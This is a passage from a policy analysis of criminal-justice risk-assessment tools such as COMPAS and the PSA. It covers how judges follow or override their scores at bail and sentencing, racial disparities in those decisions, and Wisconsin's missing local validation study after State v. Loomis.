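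Virginia intended the tool only to reduce the use of jail and prison. Sentences became about 7% shorter for the fifth of defendants with the lowest predicted scores but about 10% longer for the fifth with the highest, and the overall incarceration rate didn't change. Stevenson and Doleac conclude that judges responded as much to the absence of a recommendation as to a recommendation. This looks like an omission error, since an unticked box is not a recommendation for a harsher sentence, yet it seems to have made some judges less willing to consider alternatives to incarceration. The longer sentences weren't necessarily mistakes, though, because the defendants with the highest scores were more likely to reoffend.

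Many of the judges' departures from the tool's recommendations had little to do with whether they believed the score. Being under 30 added 13 points to a defendant's score, while five or more previous adult incarcerations added only nine. But judges have traditionally treated youth as a reason for leniency. A judge may accept that a 20-year-old is likely to reoffend and still think he deserves a shorter sentence. After Virginia introduced the tool, the chance of incarceration rose by four percentage points for defendants under 23 relative to older ones. In a simulation where judges followed every recommendation, it rose by 15 percentage points.

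The tool's influence also appeared to decline over time, which is evidence against judges growing dependent on it. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that judges didn't find it useful. They found no robust evidence that the tool reduced reoffending, and in the published version (2024), they again report no detectable gains in public safety or reductions in incarceration.

The researchers found no evidence that the tool changed racial disparities across the state, although they couldn't rule out a 12% increase in black defendants' sentences relative to white defendants'. Disparities grew in the courts where the tool had the most influence, partly because black defendants had higher scores and partly because judges were more lenient towards white defendants with high scores than towards black defendants with the same scores.

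Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders* reports a similar pattern in a study by Ho. When the tool recommended probation for low-risk offenders, judges rejected the recommendation more often if the defendant was black. Black defendants received probation 6% less often than similar white defendants, and their jail terms were a month longer on average.

### Which judges improve on the tool

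Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, tested whether judges override a tool in the right cases, using 37,855 bail cases before 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city. The judges overrode the tool's recommendation in 18% of cases, rejecting 12% of recommendations to release and 54% of recommendations to detain.

A judge may override a tool simply because she is more lenient than its designers, which isn't a mistake about risk. So the researchers compared each judge with the tool at the same release rate. Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 16 of the 80 commit a new crime or miss court. The researchers estimated how many of the 80 lowest-scoring defendants would have done so if she had released them instead. If the estimate is 13, her departures from the tool's ranking led to three extra cases of misconduct.

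Some defendants whom the tool would have released were in jail, so the researchers had to estimate how they would have behaved if released. The court assigned cases to judges more or less at random, so the judges saw similar mixes of defendants. Some judges released nearly everyone below a given score, so the outcomes in their cases were close to what would have happened if the whole group had been released. The researchers extended the trend across judges to estimate the outcomes for a hypothetical judge who released everyone in that group.

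About 90% of the judges did worse than the tool when they overrode it, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random. On average, the judges' discretion raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%.

The better judges overrode the tool about as often as the others, and for defendants with similar recorded characteristics, but they seem to have made better use of facts that the tool ignored. The weaker judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address. After hearing a case in which someone on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent offence, they detained more low-risk defendants, with no detectable reduction in misconduct. In a survey, the weaker judges gave more importance to demographic factors such as race, and the better ones to mental health, drug problems and financial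 resources.

These results seem to conflict with those from Dane County, where the judge did better than the PSA. But Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the PSA with its own cut-off for cash bail, which was stricter than the judge's, while Angelova and colleagues gave their tool the same release rate as each judge. A tool can rank defendants by risk better than a judge does and still make more errors if its cut-off is too strict. The studies also involved different tools and judges.

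Angelova and colleagues also assume that the judges were trying only to prevent misconduct, the one aim the law allowed them at bail. The same method wouldn't work well at sentencing, where a judge who is lenient to a young defendant may have assessed his risk correctly.

### What the averages can hide

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude from these studies and others that risk tools have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions, and that the evidence does not suggest judges over-rely on them. They think the fading effect in Virginia should ease fears of automation bias.

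Their evidence for small effects includes a meta-analysis of 22 observational studies, which linked the use of risk tools to 37% lower odds of incarceration. If half of defendants would otherwise have been incarcerated, that reduction would lower the share to about 39%, which isn't obviously a small effect. But the evidence is weak, because more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias.

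The review's literature search wasn't systematic, and the best studies cover only a few tools, nearly all in American courts. The high override rates they report don't rule out over-reliance, because a judge who rejects 18% of a tool's recommendations may still be accepting too many of the rest.

Critics can accept that average effects are small and still worry about particular defendants. As in the experiments on warnings, changes that improve decisions and changes that worsen them can cancel out, so a judge's error rate may stay the same even if she relied too much on the tool in some cases.

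The cut-offs provide some evidence for this worry. In the mid-Atlantic city, release rates dropped by nearly 14 percentage points where the recommendation changed from release to detention. Judges saw scores from 1 to 6, each of which covered a range of finer scores. Defendants with a 6 were riskier on average than those with a 5, so it was reasonable to treat the two groups differently. But a defendant with a low 6 posed almost the same risk as one with a high 5, and he could be detained because of the label. The judges had the information to calculate the finer score, but the main report didn't show it.

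A more direct way to test for automation bias is to see what people do when the advice is wrong. A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, let De-Arteaga and colleagues do this. Hotline workers there use a risk score to help decide which reports of child maltreatment to investigate, and the fault caused some scores to be displayed incorrectly. Workers were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. This is encouraging, but many of the errors were small, and the workers could check the score against the caller's account and the family's records.

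De-Arteaga and colleagues also cite research on Maryland judges who received sentencing recommendations that contained human errors. The judges tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly too high, but for violent offences they were more likely to follow ones that were mistakenly too low. An average across all the errors would have hidden this difference.

Nobody has run a randomised trial of COMPAS at sentencing. In Dane County, Virginia and the mid-Atlantic city, judges could find out which facts went into a score, so they had some chance of noticing when it was misleading. A Wisconsin judge with a COMPAS score has less chance. She might trust the score less as a result, or she might follow it in cases where a published tool would have given her reason to doubt it. The existing studies can't show which is more likely.

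### When more scepticism makes decisions worse

A general warning encourages judges to override the score more often but doesn't help them choose when. In the mid-Atlantic city, this would probably have increased misconduct, since most judges there were already making poor overrides. In Dane County, making judges more doubtful of the recommendations might have spared some defendants unnecessary cash bail, but it could also have led judges to impose it on others who had been recommended for signature bonds.

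At sentencing, scepticism about low scores could be especially harmful to defendants. Virginia judges already declined more than half of the recommendations for alternative punishment. Several judges told Stevenson and Doleac that a low score helps protect a lenient judge from blame if the defendant reoffends. Virginia's separate tool for sex offenders could only raise the top of the recommended range, yet sentences for rape fell by about 24% after the state introduced it. Stevenson and Doleac think judges may have felt safer being lenient when they could point to a low score. A warning that casts doubt on every score weakens the protection from blame that a low score gives them.

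The warning could also widen racial disparities. If judges are quicker to reject low scores for black defendants, as Ho found, a general warning about the scores may give them another justification for doing so. The Wisconsin court's caution about minority offenders covers only the danger that the tool classifies too many of them as high risk, so it doesn't discourage a judge from rejecting a black defendant's low score.

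## Institutional pressure to use the tools

A judge who understands every caution may still follow a risk score because of pressure rather than trust in the score. The Harvard comment on *Loomis* makes this its last objection. The pressure could come from endorsements, legal mandates, a heavy workload, or the blame she would face if someone she released committed a crime.

Pressure on courts to adopt a tool is different from pressure on judges to follow it. A state can print a score on every report, and its judges can still ignore it. The Harvard comment gives good evidence that courts are pressured to adopt these tools, but much less that judges are pressured to follow them.

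### Endorsements

An endorsement could affect sentences by making judges trust the tool. A judge who sees that respected bodies support risk tools might assume that someone competent has checked them, and give the score more weight than its accuracy warrants.

Bradley opened the *Loomis* opinion by citing a 2007 resolution in which the Conference of Chief Justices committed to supporting sentencing policies "based on the best research evidence", and the American Bar Association's call for states to adopt risk assessment tools. The Harvard comment also cites section 6B.09 of the Model Penal Code, a set of model laws for state legislatures, which endorsed evidence-based sentencing in a 2011 draft. Wisconsin's supreme court had set up a subcommittee in 2004 to study policies for improving public safety and reducing incarceration, and Bradley wrote that the state had been "at the forefront" of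 evidence-based practices. The court that warns Wisconsin judges about the tools had therefore promoted the movement behind them.

Neither of the endorsements that Bradley cites is specific to COMPAS. The bar association was worried that imprisoning low-risk people with higher-risk ones makes them more likely to reoffend. That is a reason to act on low scores, but not to lengthen a sentence because of a high one. Judges could also hear doubts from senior officials such as the US attorney general, Eric Holder, who cautioned in 2014 that risk assessments might worsen unjust disparities.

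*State v. Loomis*, the Harvard comment, argues that widespread endorsement signals to judges that the tools are reliable, but it doesn't measure any effect on their decisions. If there is such an effect, a warning is well suited to countering it, because endorsements influence judges by shaping what they believe about the tools. A judge who assumes that an endorsed tool is suitable for sentencing learns from the warning that nobody had validated COMPAS in Wisconsin and that Northpointe didn't build it for that purpose.

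### Laws that require a score

A law can require an official to calculate a score, require the judge to consider it, or require her to give a reason for departing from it. A judge who must consider a score can still give it no weight. Wisconsin's corrections department chose COMPAS as its statewide tool in 2012, but *Loomis* permits judges to consider the scores without requiring them to.

In 2010 Pennsylvania's legislature ordered the state's sentencing commission to develop a sentencing tool, which judges later ignored. Between 2017 and 2019 the commission received more than 100 public testimonies about the tool, overwhelmingly negative, but its staff said they had no choice under the law. Courts began using the tool in July 2020. It adds up points for facts such as age, gender and prior convictions, but the judge doesn't see the total. If the defendant's risk is low or high, the judge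 sees "Additional Information", a recommendation to order a presentence report. Otherwise the judge sees "NA". The commission hoped the extra reports would help judges find candidates for alternative sentences.

For *Ghosting the Machine* (2023), Pruss interviewed 15 judges in five Pennsylvania counties. Only two regularly consulted the tool, and neither could remember it affecting a decision about whether to order a report. Others called it "useless" or "a waste of time". Several didn't know where to find the recommendation on their forms, and one, who didn't believe the county had such a tool, phoned a supervising judge during the interview. The commission's own analysis also found no change in how often judges ordered reports.

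Pruss puts more weight on organisational causes. Judges already had habits about ordering reports, the commission had removed the scores from the form in response to criticism, and the pandemic had disrupted the commission's training campaign. General distrust of algorithms doesn't explain this well, because most of the judges favoured using data and a small majority supported risk tools at some stage of the criminal process. One judge who worried about racial bias in the tool still called risk assessment "science, so we need to use it".

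The interviews probably overstate how much Pennsylvania judges know about the tool, since Pruss approached 86 judges and those who agreed to talk were likely to be unusually interested. But a label that recommends more paperwork is much easier to ignore than three COMPAS bars that a prosecutor can cite in court. Pennsylvania's experience is good evidence that a mandate alone doesn't make judges use a tool, but it isn't much evidence of how Wisconsin judges treat a score they can see.

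### Workload

A judge with a long list of cases can't study each file in full or question each defendant at length, so a risk score that summarises the defendant's record saves her work, and she has no time to check it. At sentencing, guilty pleas could add to the problem by making her depend on the presentence report.

There is good evidence that judges are rushed at bail. The National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers' *Making Sense of Pretrial Risk Assessments* describes judges who often make release decisions "in a matter of seconds". The sociologist Sino Esthappan interviewed judges in four large criminal courts for *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2024). Some said they used the scores for efficiency, according to techyes' news account of the research, *Pretrial risk assessment algorithms research* (2024).

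None of these sources measures whether busier judges rely more on scores. A short hearing leaves judges little time to consider any of the evidence, including the score, and a judge who calls a score efficient hasn't said how much weight she gives it. The Harvard comment mentions guilty pleas to explain why the presentence report matters, not to show that judges defer to the score inside it. It is plausible that busier judges rely more on scores, since time pressure increases automation bias in other settings. A direct test would compare how often the same judge follows a tool's recommendations on busy and quiet days.

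A heavy workload can also push judges away from a tool. In Pennsylvania, a presentence report can take 60 days or longer, so following the recommendation to order one could keep a low-risk defendant in jail while the judge waited. One judge refused to let someone sit in jail for eight more weeks "because some computer program said so". Nearly half of the judges Pruss interviewed didn't find the reports helpful. In many counties, this was because they could learn the same facts by talking to the defendant. This suggests that judges' dependence on presentence reports varies more than the Harvard comment implies.

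COMPAS scores don't cause that kind of delay, because they are already in the report when it reaches the judge. The warning adds a paragraph for a busy judge to read but gives her no extra time to act on it. A rushed judge who distrusts the score may still not study the file. At bail, she may instead use something cruder, such as a bail schedule, which sets an amount based on the charge. NACDL reports that nearly 70% of counties rely on these schedules to some degree.

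### Blame for a release that goes wrong

People can see a judge's mistake when a defendant she releases commits a crime, but not when she jails someone who would have behaved well. McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, an article for the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, points out that this imbalance may push judges towards harsher decisions than the risk justifies. It exists without any tool, but a tool can change how much of the blame the judge expects to bear.

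The economist Alex Albright sets out the reasoning in a simple model of bail. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, assumes that a judge requires money bail when:

chance of detention × cost to her of detaining him < chance of misconduct × cost to her of misconduct

Misconduct here means a new arrest or a missed court date after release without money bail. The harms are those the judge expects, mainly to her reputation.

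Suppose a judge thinks a defendant has a 20% chance of misconduct, and puts the blame she would face for it at 10 units. Releasing him without money bail has an expected loss of 2 units. If requiring money bail has an expected loss of 1.5, she requires it. Now suppose the legislature recommends release for defendants like him, and she expects it to take 30% of the blame. Her share falls to 7 units and the expected loss from release falls to 1.4, so she releases him. She still thinks his risk is 20%. Information alone would have changed her decision only if it had lowered her estimate below 15%.

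### Kentucky's bail recommendations

Albright tested this idea using a 2011 Kentucky law. Officials there already scored defendants from 0 to 24 with a checklist of 12 questions, and labelled scores of 0 to 5 low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 or more high. An officer described each case to a judge by phone, and could mention the label but not the points. The judge decided within a few minutes. From June 2011 the law recommended release without money bail for everyone with a low or moderate label, and made no recommendation for the rest. A judge who disagreed only had to give the officer a reason, which could be as short as "flight risk".

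The new law did not change the scoring method. If a recommendation affects judges only by informing them about risk, the law should not have changed the decisions of a judge who already knew the risk label. If a recommendation also protects her from blame, she should have become more lenient towards low- and moderate-risk defendants.

Judges became more lenient. Across more than 130,000 cases, release without money bail rose by about 15 percentage points for low- and moderate-risk defendants, relative to high-risk ones. This was an increase of about half from a starting rate of 31%.

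The law also made discussing the label compulsory, so some judges may have been hearing it for the first time. Albright accounted for this by examining the two boundaries between labels. At the boundary between low and moderate risk, the label changes but the recommendation doesn't. The label made a difference of 7.9 points there before the law and 9.9 after it, which suggests that judges had already been using it in about 80% of cases.

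At the boundary between moderate and high risk, the gap in lenient decisions grew from 6.5 percentage points to 12.7. After allowing for judges who hadn't used the label before, Albright attributes 4.6 to 6.2 points of the increase to the recommendation itself. Only 16% of defendants just above the boundary avoided money bail, so the recommendation made lenient decisions about 30 to 40% more common in these borderline cases.

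Lenient decisions rose from 66% to about 81% for people charged with misdemeanours who had none of the checklist's risk factors. This is the most persuasive result because judges hardly needed a label to know that these defendants were low risk.

These results are strong evidence that the recommendation did more than inform judges about risk, but weaker evidence that it worked by reducing blame. Judges may have followed it because they respected the legislature's wishes, or because agreeing was slightly easier than giving a reason for disagreeing. The data also cover less than three months before the law, so the earlier gaps at the boundaries are uncertain. Albright's evidence about blame is anecdotal, such as New York judges telling courtrooms that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to.

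About 90% of cases qualified for the lenient recommendation. If judges had always followed it, the share of low- and moderate-risk defendants released before trial would have risen by 37 percentage points, according to American Constitution Society (2018), a report on the same reform. It actually rose by four points, from 63% to 67%. Release probably rose less than lenient bail did because many of the defendants who no longer had to pay would have found the money anyway.

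### The racial gap in Kentucky

Before the law took effect, black and white defendants with low or moderate scores were about equally likely to avoid money bail, but afterwards white defendants were about ten percentage points more likely to avoid it. An earlier version of Albright's paper, *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (2024), estimates that the recommendation raised the rate of lenient decisions by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and 9.4 for black defendants.

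Little of this racial difference comes from individual judges treating black and white defendants differently. When Albright let the response to the law vary by judge, the difference shrank by three-quarters and was no longer statistically significant. Judges with a larger share of black defendants changed their decisions less, with a response about four points smaller for every ten-point increase in that share.

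Albright reports that Megan Stevenson's 2018 study of the same law found a similar pattern. Judges who saw more white defendants became more lenient, and once Stevenson allowed for different trends in different courts, she found no remaining change in racial disparities. By that estimate, the law did not make individual courts more unequal, but black defendants statewide still benefited less from it.

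Kentucky elects its judges, and Albright suggests that a recommendation may give them less protection from political blame in more racially mixed places. This is a reasonable guess, but other differences between the counties could explain the pattern. The link between how a judge responds to recommendations and the share of her defendants who are black is no longer statistically significant once the analysis accounts for whether the county is rural.

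A warning about racial bias in the scores wouldn't have addressed the gap Albright found between black and white defendants with identical scores. That gap came from how judges in different places responded to the same recommendation.

### Using scores selectively

The judges Esthappan interviewed also thought about blame, but it didn't make them follow every score. How a decision would reflect on them strongly affected whether they trusted the score. According to techyes, they often deferred to the score when they saw a charge as the result of poverty or addiction, because a mistake posed little risk to their reputations. One judge compared the role to calling "balls and strikes".

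This fits Albright's model only partly. If a score mainly protected judges from blame, they should value it most in dangerous cases, where a mistake would bring the most blame. But the interviews suggest that judges may rely on the tool most freely when they need little protection. A low score may be a weak excuse after a serious crime, or judges may prefer their own judgment when more is at stake. The interviews record only what judges said about their decisions, so they can't show how often the scores changed those decisions.

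Selective use also makes a judge's attitude to a tool hard to summarise, because she can defer to it in a drug case and dismiss it in an assault case on the same day. A warning that makes her more sceptical in general might change only her decision in the drug case, where she has little at stake.

### How a warning affects blame

The Kentucky law recommended only leniency, so its effects can't show whether a high score makes judges harsher by making it riskier for them to ignore the score. A case in Milwaukee suggests that it might. The district attorney there faced calls for removal over low bail for a man who went on to commit a lethal crime. Part of the complaint, Albright notes, was that the bail was "not consistent with" the man's risk assessment.

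The prospect of being blamed for disregarding a high score could affect a judge's decision more than the information in the score does. Suppose a sentencing judge is considering probation for a defendant who she thinks has a 30% chance of reoffending, and she expects 10 units of blame if he does. Her expected blame for granting probation is 3 units. She then sees a high score, discounts it properly, and raises her estimate to 37.5%, which brings her expected blame to 3.75 units. But she also expects reporters to mention the high score if he reoffends, which would raise the blame to 13 units and so brings her expected blame to about 4.9. The larger part of the increase comes from the extra blame, which would remain even if she judged his risk perfectly.

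The warning may reduce that extra blame a little. A judge who gives probation to a high-scoring defendant can point out that the state's highest court told her not to let the score determine the sentence. That would help her with an appeals court or another judge, but probably less with voters, and Wisconsin elects its judges too.

Kentucky's legislature recommended a particular decision to judges and so accepted some responsibility for it. Wisconsin's warning offers judges less protection. It doesn't recommend any decision, so a judge who discounts a high score still takes the risk of doing so herself.

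## Local validation as a safeguard

A judge who discounts a high score could better justify her decision if she had figures on how often people with that score reoffend in Wisconsin. Local validation, which means testing a tool on the population of the jurisdiction that uses it, could supply those figures. It could also address the complaint that the warning doesn't show how strong the criticisms of COMPAS are. The *Loomis* court told judges that nobody had completed such a study in Wisconsin, but still let them use the scores.

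### How a validation study works

Researchers begin with people the tool has already scored. They choose an outcome, such as a new arrest, follow everyone for the same length of time, and compare the scores with what happened. The Access to Justice Lab's *Validation of the PSA in McLean County IL* (2025), for example, covers bail scores an Illinois county calculated between January 2016 and January 2020. The lab took its data from a repository that combines records from several county sources.

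AUC measures how well the scores rank people. A calibration table gives the share of people at each score who reoffended, which is the easiest result for a judge to use. Researchers should also report error rates by race, sex and age, because a tool that works well on average can still work badly for a particular group.

Predictive value can fall while AUC stays the same, as the report's first invented tool showed. To see why, suppose two states each use a second invented tool on 1,000 people, and in both states it labels as high risk 60% of the people who reoffend and 30% of those who don't.

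| | State where half reoffend | State where a quarter reoffend |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 250 |
| Reoffenders labelled high risk | 300 | 150 |
| Others labelled high risk | 150 | 225 |
| Predictive value | 300 / 450 = 67% | 150 / 375 = 40% |
| AUC | 0.65 | 0.65 |

The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen reoffender scores higher than a randomly chosen non-reoffender, with ties counted as half. Only the reoffender has the label in 42% of such pairs (0.6 × 0.7), and both or neither have it in 46%, so the AUC is 42% plus half of 46%, or 65%. Every pair contains one person of each kind, however rare reoffenders are, so the base rate does not affect the AUC, and a vendor could truthfully report the same figure in both states.

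A judge who knew the local base rate could correct for this herself, because the label doubles the odds of reoffending in both states. But that works only if the 60% and the 30% stay the same from place to place, and they often don't. *Validation of the COMPAS at the Bernalillo County Metropolitan Detention Center* (Severson, 2026) cites earlier research that found risk tools tend to predict less well in new settings than in the study that first validated them.

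The base rate also depends on what researchers count as reoffending. Of the people who left Wisconsin's prisons in fiscal year 2021, police rearrested 52.8% within three years, but only 33.1% returned to prison, according to the Wisconsin Department of Corrections' *Becky Young Recidivism Reduction Annual Report Fiscal Year 2025* (2025). If the invented tool labeled as high-risk 60% of the people who reoffend and 30% of those who don't, whichever outcome counted as reoffending, the label would mean a 69% chance of rearrest and a 50% chance of return to prison. A real tool would probably predict one outcome better than the other, but a judge can make little use of a percentage without knowing which outcome it refers to.

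Base rates also change over time. The share of people who returned to prison within three years peaked at 47.3% for those released in fiscal 2006 and had fallen to 31.2% for those released in fiscal 2020. That decline would lower the invented tool's predictive value from 64% to 48%. A state that validated its tool only once could be giving judges a badly outdated figure.

### What Wisconsin's norming changed

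Norming, unlike validation, requires no information about who reoffended, because a COMPAS score is only a rank. If everyone in the state became half as likely to reoffend but their order stayed the same, COMPAS would still rate the same top 30 percent as high risk.

A person's rank depends on whom the tool compares him with. The Wisconsin Department of Corrections' undated draft *Comparison of CORE Norm Groups* compared Wisconsin scores from 2012 and 2013 with those of a mixed norm group of 7,381 people from six other states. Wisconsin people under supervision in the community scored lower than the norm group, and Wisconsin prisoners scored higher. A man on probation might therefore get a 7 (medium) when ranked against the mixed group but an 8 (high) when ranked against other people on probation, even though his record and his chance of reoffending are the same.

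The department switched to Wisconsin norm groups on 25 January 2016. The main group consisted of 76,776 Wisconsin assessments, and the department compared men only with men and women only with women. Hoy told staff in a notice that he expected no dramatic changes in scores and that the new norms wouldn't apply to people already assessed. He also wrote that the larger and more recent sample would increase the tool's "validity". A larger sample makes the ranks more precise, but he reported no comparison between the scores and later arrests, so readers of the notice couldn't tell whether the new categories predicted reoffending any better than the old ones.

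Six months later the supreme court required presentence reports to state that COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample. This was true for Loomis, whom Judge Horne had sentenced in 2013, but already wrong for anyone assessed after the January switch. The more important part of the caution, that nobody had completed a cross-validation study for Wisconsin, was still correct.

### Whether a validation study followed

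Wisconsin's corrections department had last validated its previous risk tool, the DOC 502, in 1984 when it hired an outside body, the Council of State Governments Justice Center, to test the tool again. The resulting study was *Validation of the Wisconsin Department of Corrections Risk Assessment Instrument*.

The department's statements about COMPAS have been vaguer. In August 2016, six weeks after the *Loomis* ruling, its reentry director answered questions from a state legislative committee in *Responses to Study Committee's Questions* (Jackson, 2016). She wrote that more than 15 states used COMPAS and that it "has been validated both internally and externally". She didn't mention that the supreme court had just noted the lack of a Wisconsin study. A legislator could easily have concluded that the question of validation was settled.

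A year later, the Wisconsin Department of Corrections acknowledged in its *Becky Young Community Corrections Recidivism Reduction Fiscal Year 2017 Report* (2017) that validation elsewhere wasn't enough and that Wisconsin's use of COMPAS "requires continuous validation". It described independent validation as "ongoing", though the department's own research unit was doing the work. Beside this passage, the department printed Bradley's remark that the justice system must keep up with the research.

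Five years later the Wisconsin Department of Corrections repeated that the tool required continuous validation but no longer mentioned a study in progress. It also announced that it had adopted a revised version, COMPAS-R Core, on 29 August 2022, which it called shorter and more transparent. A study of the older version would not have shown how well the new one predicts, so the department would have needed to test the new one too.

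The Wisconsin Department of Corrections named no completed Wisconsin study in its *Becky Young Recidivism Reduction Annual Report Fiscal Year 2024* (2024) or in its accounts of COMPAS for fiscal 2025. It also mentioned no change to the court's caution, although the part about the national sample had needed changing since Bradley wrote it. The department may have carried out a study without publishing it, but judges and defendants couldn't use it without seeing it.

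The department has the data it needs to fill this gap. By mid-2022 it and its partners had completed 499,346 COMPAS assessments. It already matches its prison releases with arrest records from the state justice department, and it compares the reoffending rates of people who finish its job programmes with those of similar people who didn't take part. Comparing COMPAS scores with the same arrest records would not be much harder.

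The closest thing to a public test is *Artificial Intelligence and Recidivism*, Loudermilk Bhatia's 2024 undergraduate thesis at the University of Chicago. Using the department's data, she found that people rated high risk returned to prison more often than those rated medium or low. She concluded that COMPAS validly identifies risk in general but still called for rigorous external validation.

Her caution was justified, because the risk level may partly cause the outcome she measured. Wisconsin uses COMPAS to decide how closely to supervise people in the community and how to respond when they break the rules. People can return to prison for breaking those rules without committing a new crime. If officers watch people rated high-risk more closely, they will catch more violations among them, and the tool will look more accurate than it is. Measuring new convictions instead would reduce this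 problem, though closer supervision also uncovers some crimes.

### What studies elsewhere have found

The two California studies in the *Loomis* opinion did different things, which explains their apparent contradiction. The 2007 report only reviewed the existing evidence on COMPAS, and Bradley noted that it could not recommend using the tool for individuals. The 2010 report, the source of the 0.70 figure for general reoffending, was a validation study. Without taking sides on the science, the justices could have concluded that California first lacked evidence and then collected some, which would have been a good reason to ask Wisconsin to do the same.

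The New York State Division of Criminal Justice Services' *New York State COMPAS-Probation Risk and Needs Assessment Study*, which satisfied New York, reported an AUC of 0.71 for people on probation, so Justice Abrahamson's "71% accuracy" was an AUC. According to the study, all 57 probation departments outside New York City used the system, mainly to plan supervision, although it also informed some court decisions about release and sanctions. The AUC for people on probation does not establish whether the same scale works as well for people whom a judge might send to prison.

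Results vary widely across tools. One review of nine sentencing tools, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi summarise, found AUCs from 0.42 to 0.82 when it included small studies. An AUC of 0.42 means the tool ranked people slightly worse than chance, though in a small study that could easily be bad luck. An older analysis of 68 studies from thirteen countries found average AUCs of 0.66 for any offending and 0.72 for violent offending. These averages support the claim that risk tools in general do better than guessing, but they can't establish how a particular tool performs in La Crosse. Few validation studies report calibration even for the place where the researchers worked.

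A local study doesn't necessarily end the argument over a risk score. Broward County, Florida, had one in 2010, six years before ProPublica's investigation. Florida State University's *Validation of the COMPAS Risk Assessment Classification Instrument* compared scores with later arrests and reported the results by sex and age. ProPublica and Northpointe still argued over data from the same county because they disagreed about which kind of error rate mattered.

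### A revalidation in a New Mexico jail

The jail in Bernalillo County, New Mexico, uses COMPAS to assign people to minimum, medium or maximum security. Northpointe validated the tool there in 2020. The county's detention policies then changed, the share of people booked on felony charges rose, and the pandemic disrupted the jail. Severson tested the tool again in a draft study dated January 2026. The study concerns misconduct inside the jail, so its figures don't apply to sentencing, but it illustrates the work involved in local validation and how much the result depends on the method.

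Severson analyzed 40,170 bookings, of which 14.4% involved at least one recorded infraction. The sample excludes people who left the jail quickly, because they never received a COMPAS score. Misconduct records were missing for six months of 2021, so he dropped 6,784 bookings that overlapped with those months. He also dropped 2,005 bookings that had no valid release date, many of them from late 2024 and involving people who were still in custody, and left out cases in which staff had overridden the tool.

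The tool barely separated minimum security from medium security once time in custody was taken into account. The share of bookings with an infraction rose with security level, from 9.9% in minimum to 16.6% in medium and 26.6% in maximum. But people in maximum security stayed for 63 days on average, compared with 22 days in minimum, so they had far more time to break a rule. For every 1,000 people in custody for 30 days, there were about 235 infractions in minimum security, 240 in medium and 276 in maximum.

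Another method that accounts for time in custody gave a result more favorable to COMPAS. Severson estimated that 33% of people in minimum security would commit an infraction within their first 90 days, compared with 40% in medium and 49% in maximum. The results differ partly because one method counts every infraction and the other counts only each person's first. A supporter or critic of COMPAS could therefore cite whichever result suited them and still be accurate.

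The AUC was 0.585, which is low, although Severson points out that using only three categories limits how high it can go. Only 8.8% of the bookings with an infraction had a maximum-security label. Treating that label as a prediction of misconduct was correct for 83.4% of bookings, while predicting no misconduct for anybody would have been correct for 85.6%. The tool was more useful for identifying people who were unlikely to commit infractions, since about 90% of minimum-security bookings involved none.

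Severson planned to compare results by age and sex, but not by race. A Wisconsin study with the same design would give judges no more information about the caution on minority offenders.

### Laws that make institutions test their tools

Wisconsin's supreme court let judges consider COMPAS scores at sentencing before anyone had tested the tool locally, and a defendant who thinks it is inaccurate has to show that himself. Bradley wrote that places using risk tools "must ensure they have the capacity for maintaining those tools" and for monitoring their accuracy, but she attached no consequence to failing to do so. The state's law on reentry services, such as job training, is a little stricter. It requires the corrections department to use "valid, reliable, and objective risk assessment instruments" when selecting people for those services, but lets the department approve the instruments itself.

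For bail, California makes the agency that uses a risk tool responsible for validating it. A 2019 law, Senate Bill 36, required pretrial services agencies to validate their tools by July 2021 and at least once every three years after that. The agency must measure how accurately the tool predicts missed court dates and new offences, check for bias by gender, race and ethnicity, and publish the studies. The law doesn't set a minimum level of accuracy, so an agency could publish a poor result and keep using the tool. But a defence lawyer could then quote that result at the bail hearing, which Loomis's lawyer had no way of doing.

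Congress went further with PATTERN, the tool that federal prisons use to decide, among other things, which prisoners can use credits towards earlier release. The tool plays no part in choosing a sentence. The First Step Act of 2018 requires the attorney general to review and validate it every year and to look for unwarranted disparities between demographic groups.

In the review published in December 2021, researchers working for the Justice Department reported scoring errors that had put some prisoners in the wrong risk category. They also found that the tool overpredicted general reoffending for many black, Hispanic and Asian prisoners compared with white prisoners. The department revised the tool and published further reviews for 2022 and 2023. The revision corrected the scoring errors, but the differences between racial groups proved harder to remove. The scoring errors are the best argument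 for making validation a recurring duty, because no judge or prisoner could have discovered them by looking at a single score.

A court can also press an agency to validate its risk tools even if no statute mentions them. In *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis prisoner, challenged five psychological and risk assessment tools that the federal prison service used in decisions such as those about security level and parole. He argued that nobody had shown they worked for Indigenous people. Canadian law requires the service to take all reasonable steps to ensure that the information it uses about an offender is as accurate as possible. The Supreme Court of Canada held that the service had breached this duty because it had known about the concern for years and kept using the tools without investigating it.

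Ewert didn't have to prove that the tools had overestimated his risk. This is the sharpest contrast with *Loomis*, where uncertainty about the tool's accuracy led only to a caution. The Canadian approach seems fairer, since the prison service, unlike a prisoner, has the records for a validation study. But the ruling had limited practical effect, because Ewert lost his constitutional claims and the court did not order the service to stop using the tools. It said that to keep using them, the service would at least have to research whether they were biased against Indigenous people. The ruling still stands as an interpretation of the prison service's duty, but it doesn't govern what Canadian judges may consider at sentencing.

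Wisconsin's justices had no identical statute to apply, but Bradley affirmed that defendants have a right to be sentenced on accurate information. The justices could have given the state a deadline for completing a validation study.

### What a validation study cannot observe

Even a careful study usually measures reoffending by counting arrests, which miss unreported crimes and include people who did nothing wrong. Wisconsin's rearrest figures also cover only arrests in Wisconsin. La Crosse is across the Mississippi from Minnesota, so a person released there could reoffend in Minnesota, a few minutes from home, without appearing in the figures.

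The selective labels problem, which complicated the Dane County bail trial, can distort validation studies too. Suppose 100 defendants have high scores at bail, and 60 of them would reoffend if released. A judge with other good information jails 50 of the 100, including 40 of those 60. Of the 50 she releases, 20 reoffend. A study of released defendants would report that 40% of high scorers reoffend, when the true figure is 60%. If another judge used the 40% figure to release more high scorers, she would be relying on a rate that is low because the first judge jailed most of the people who would have reoffended.

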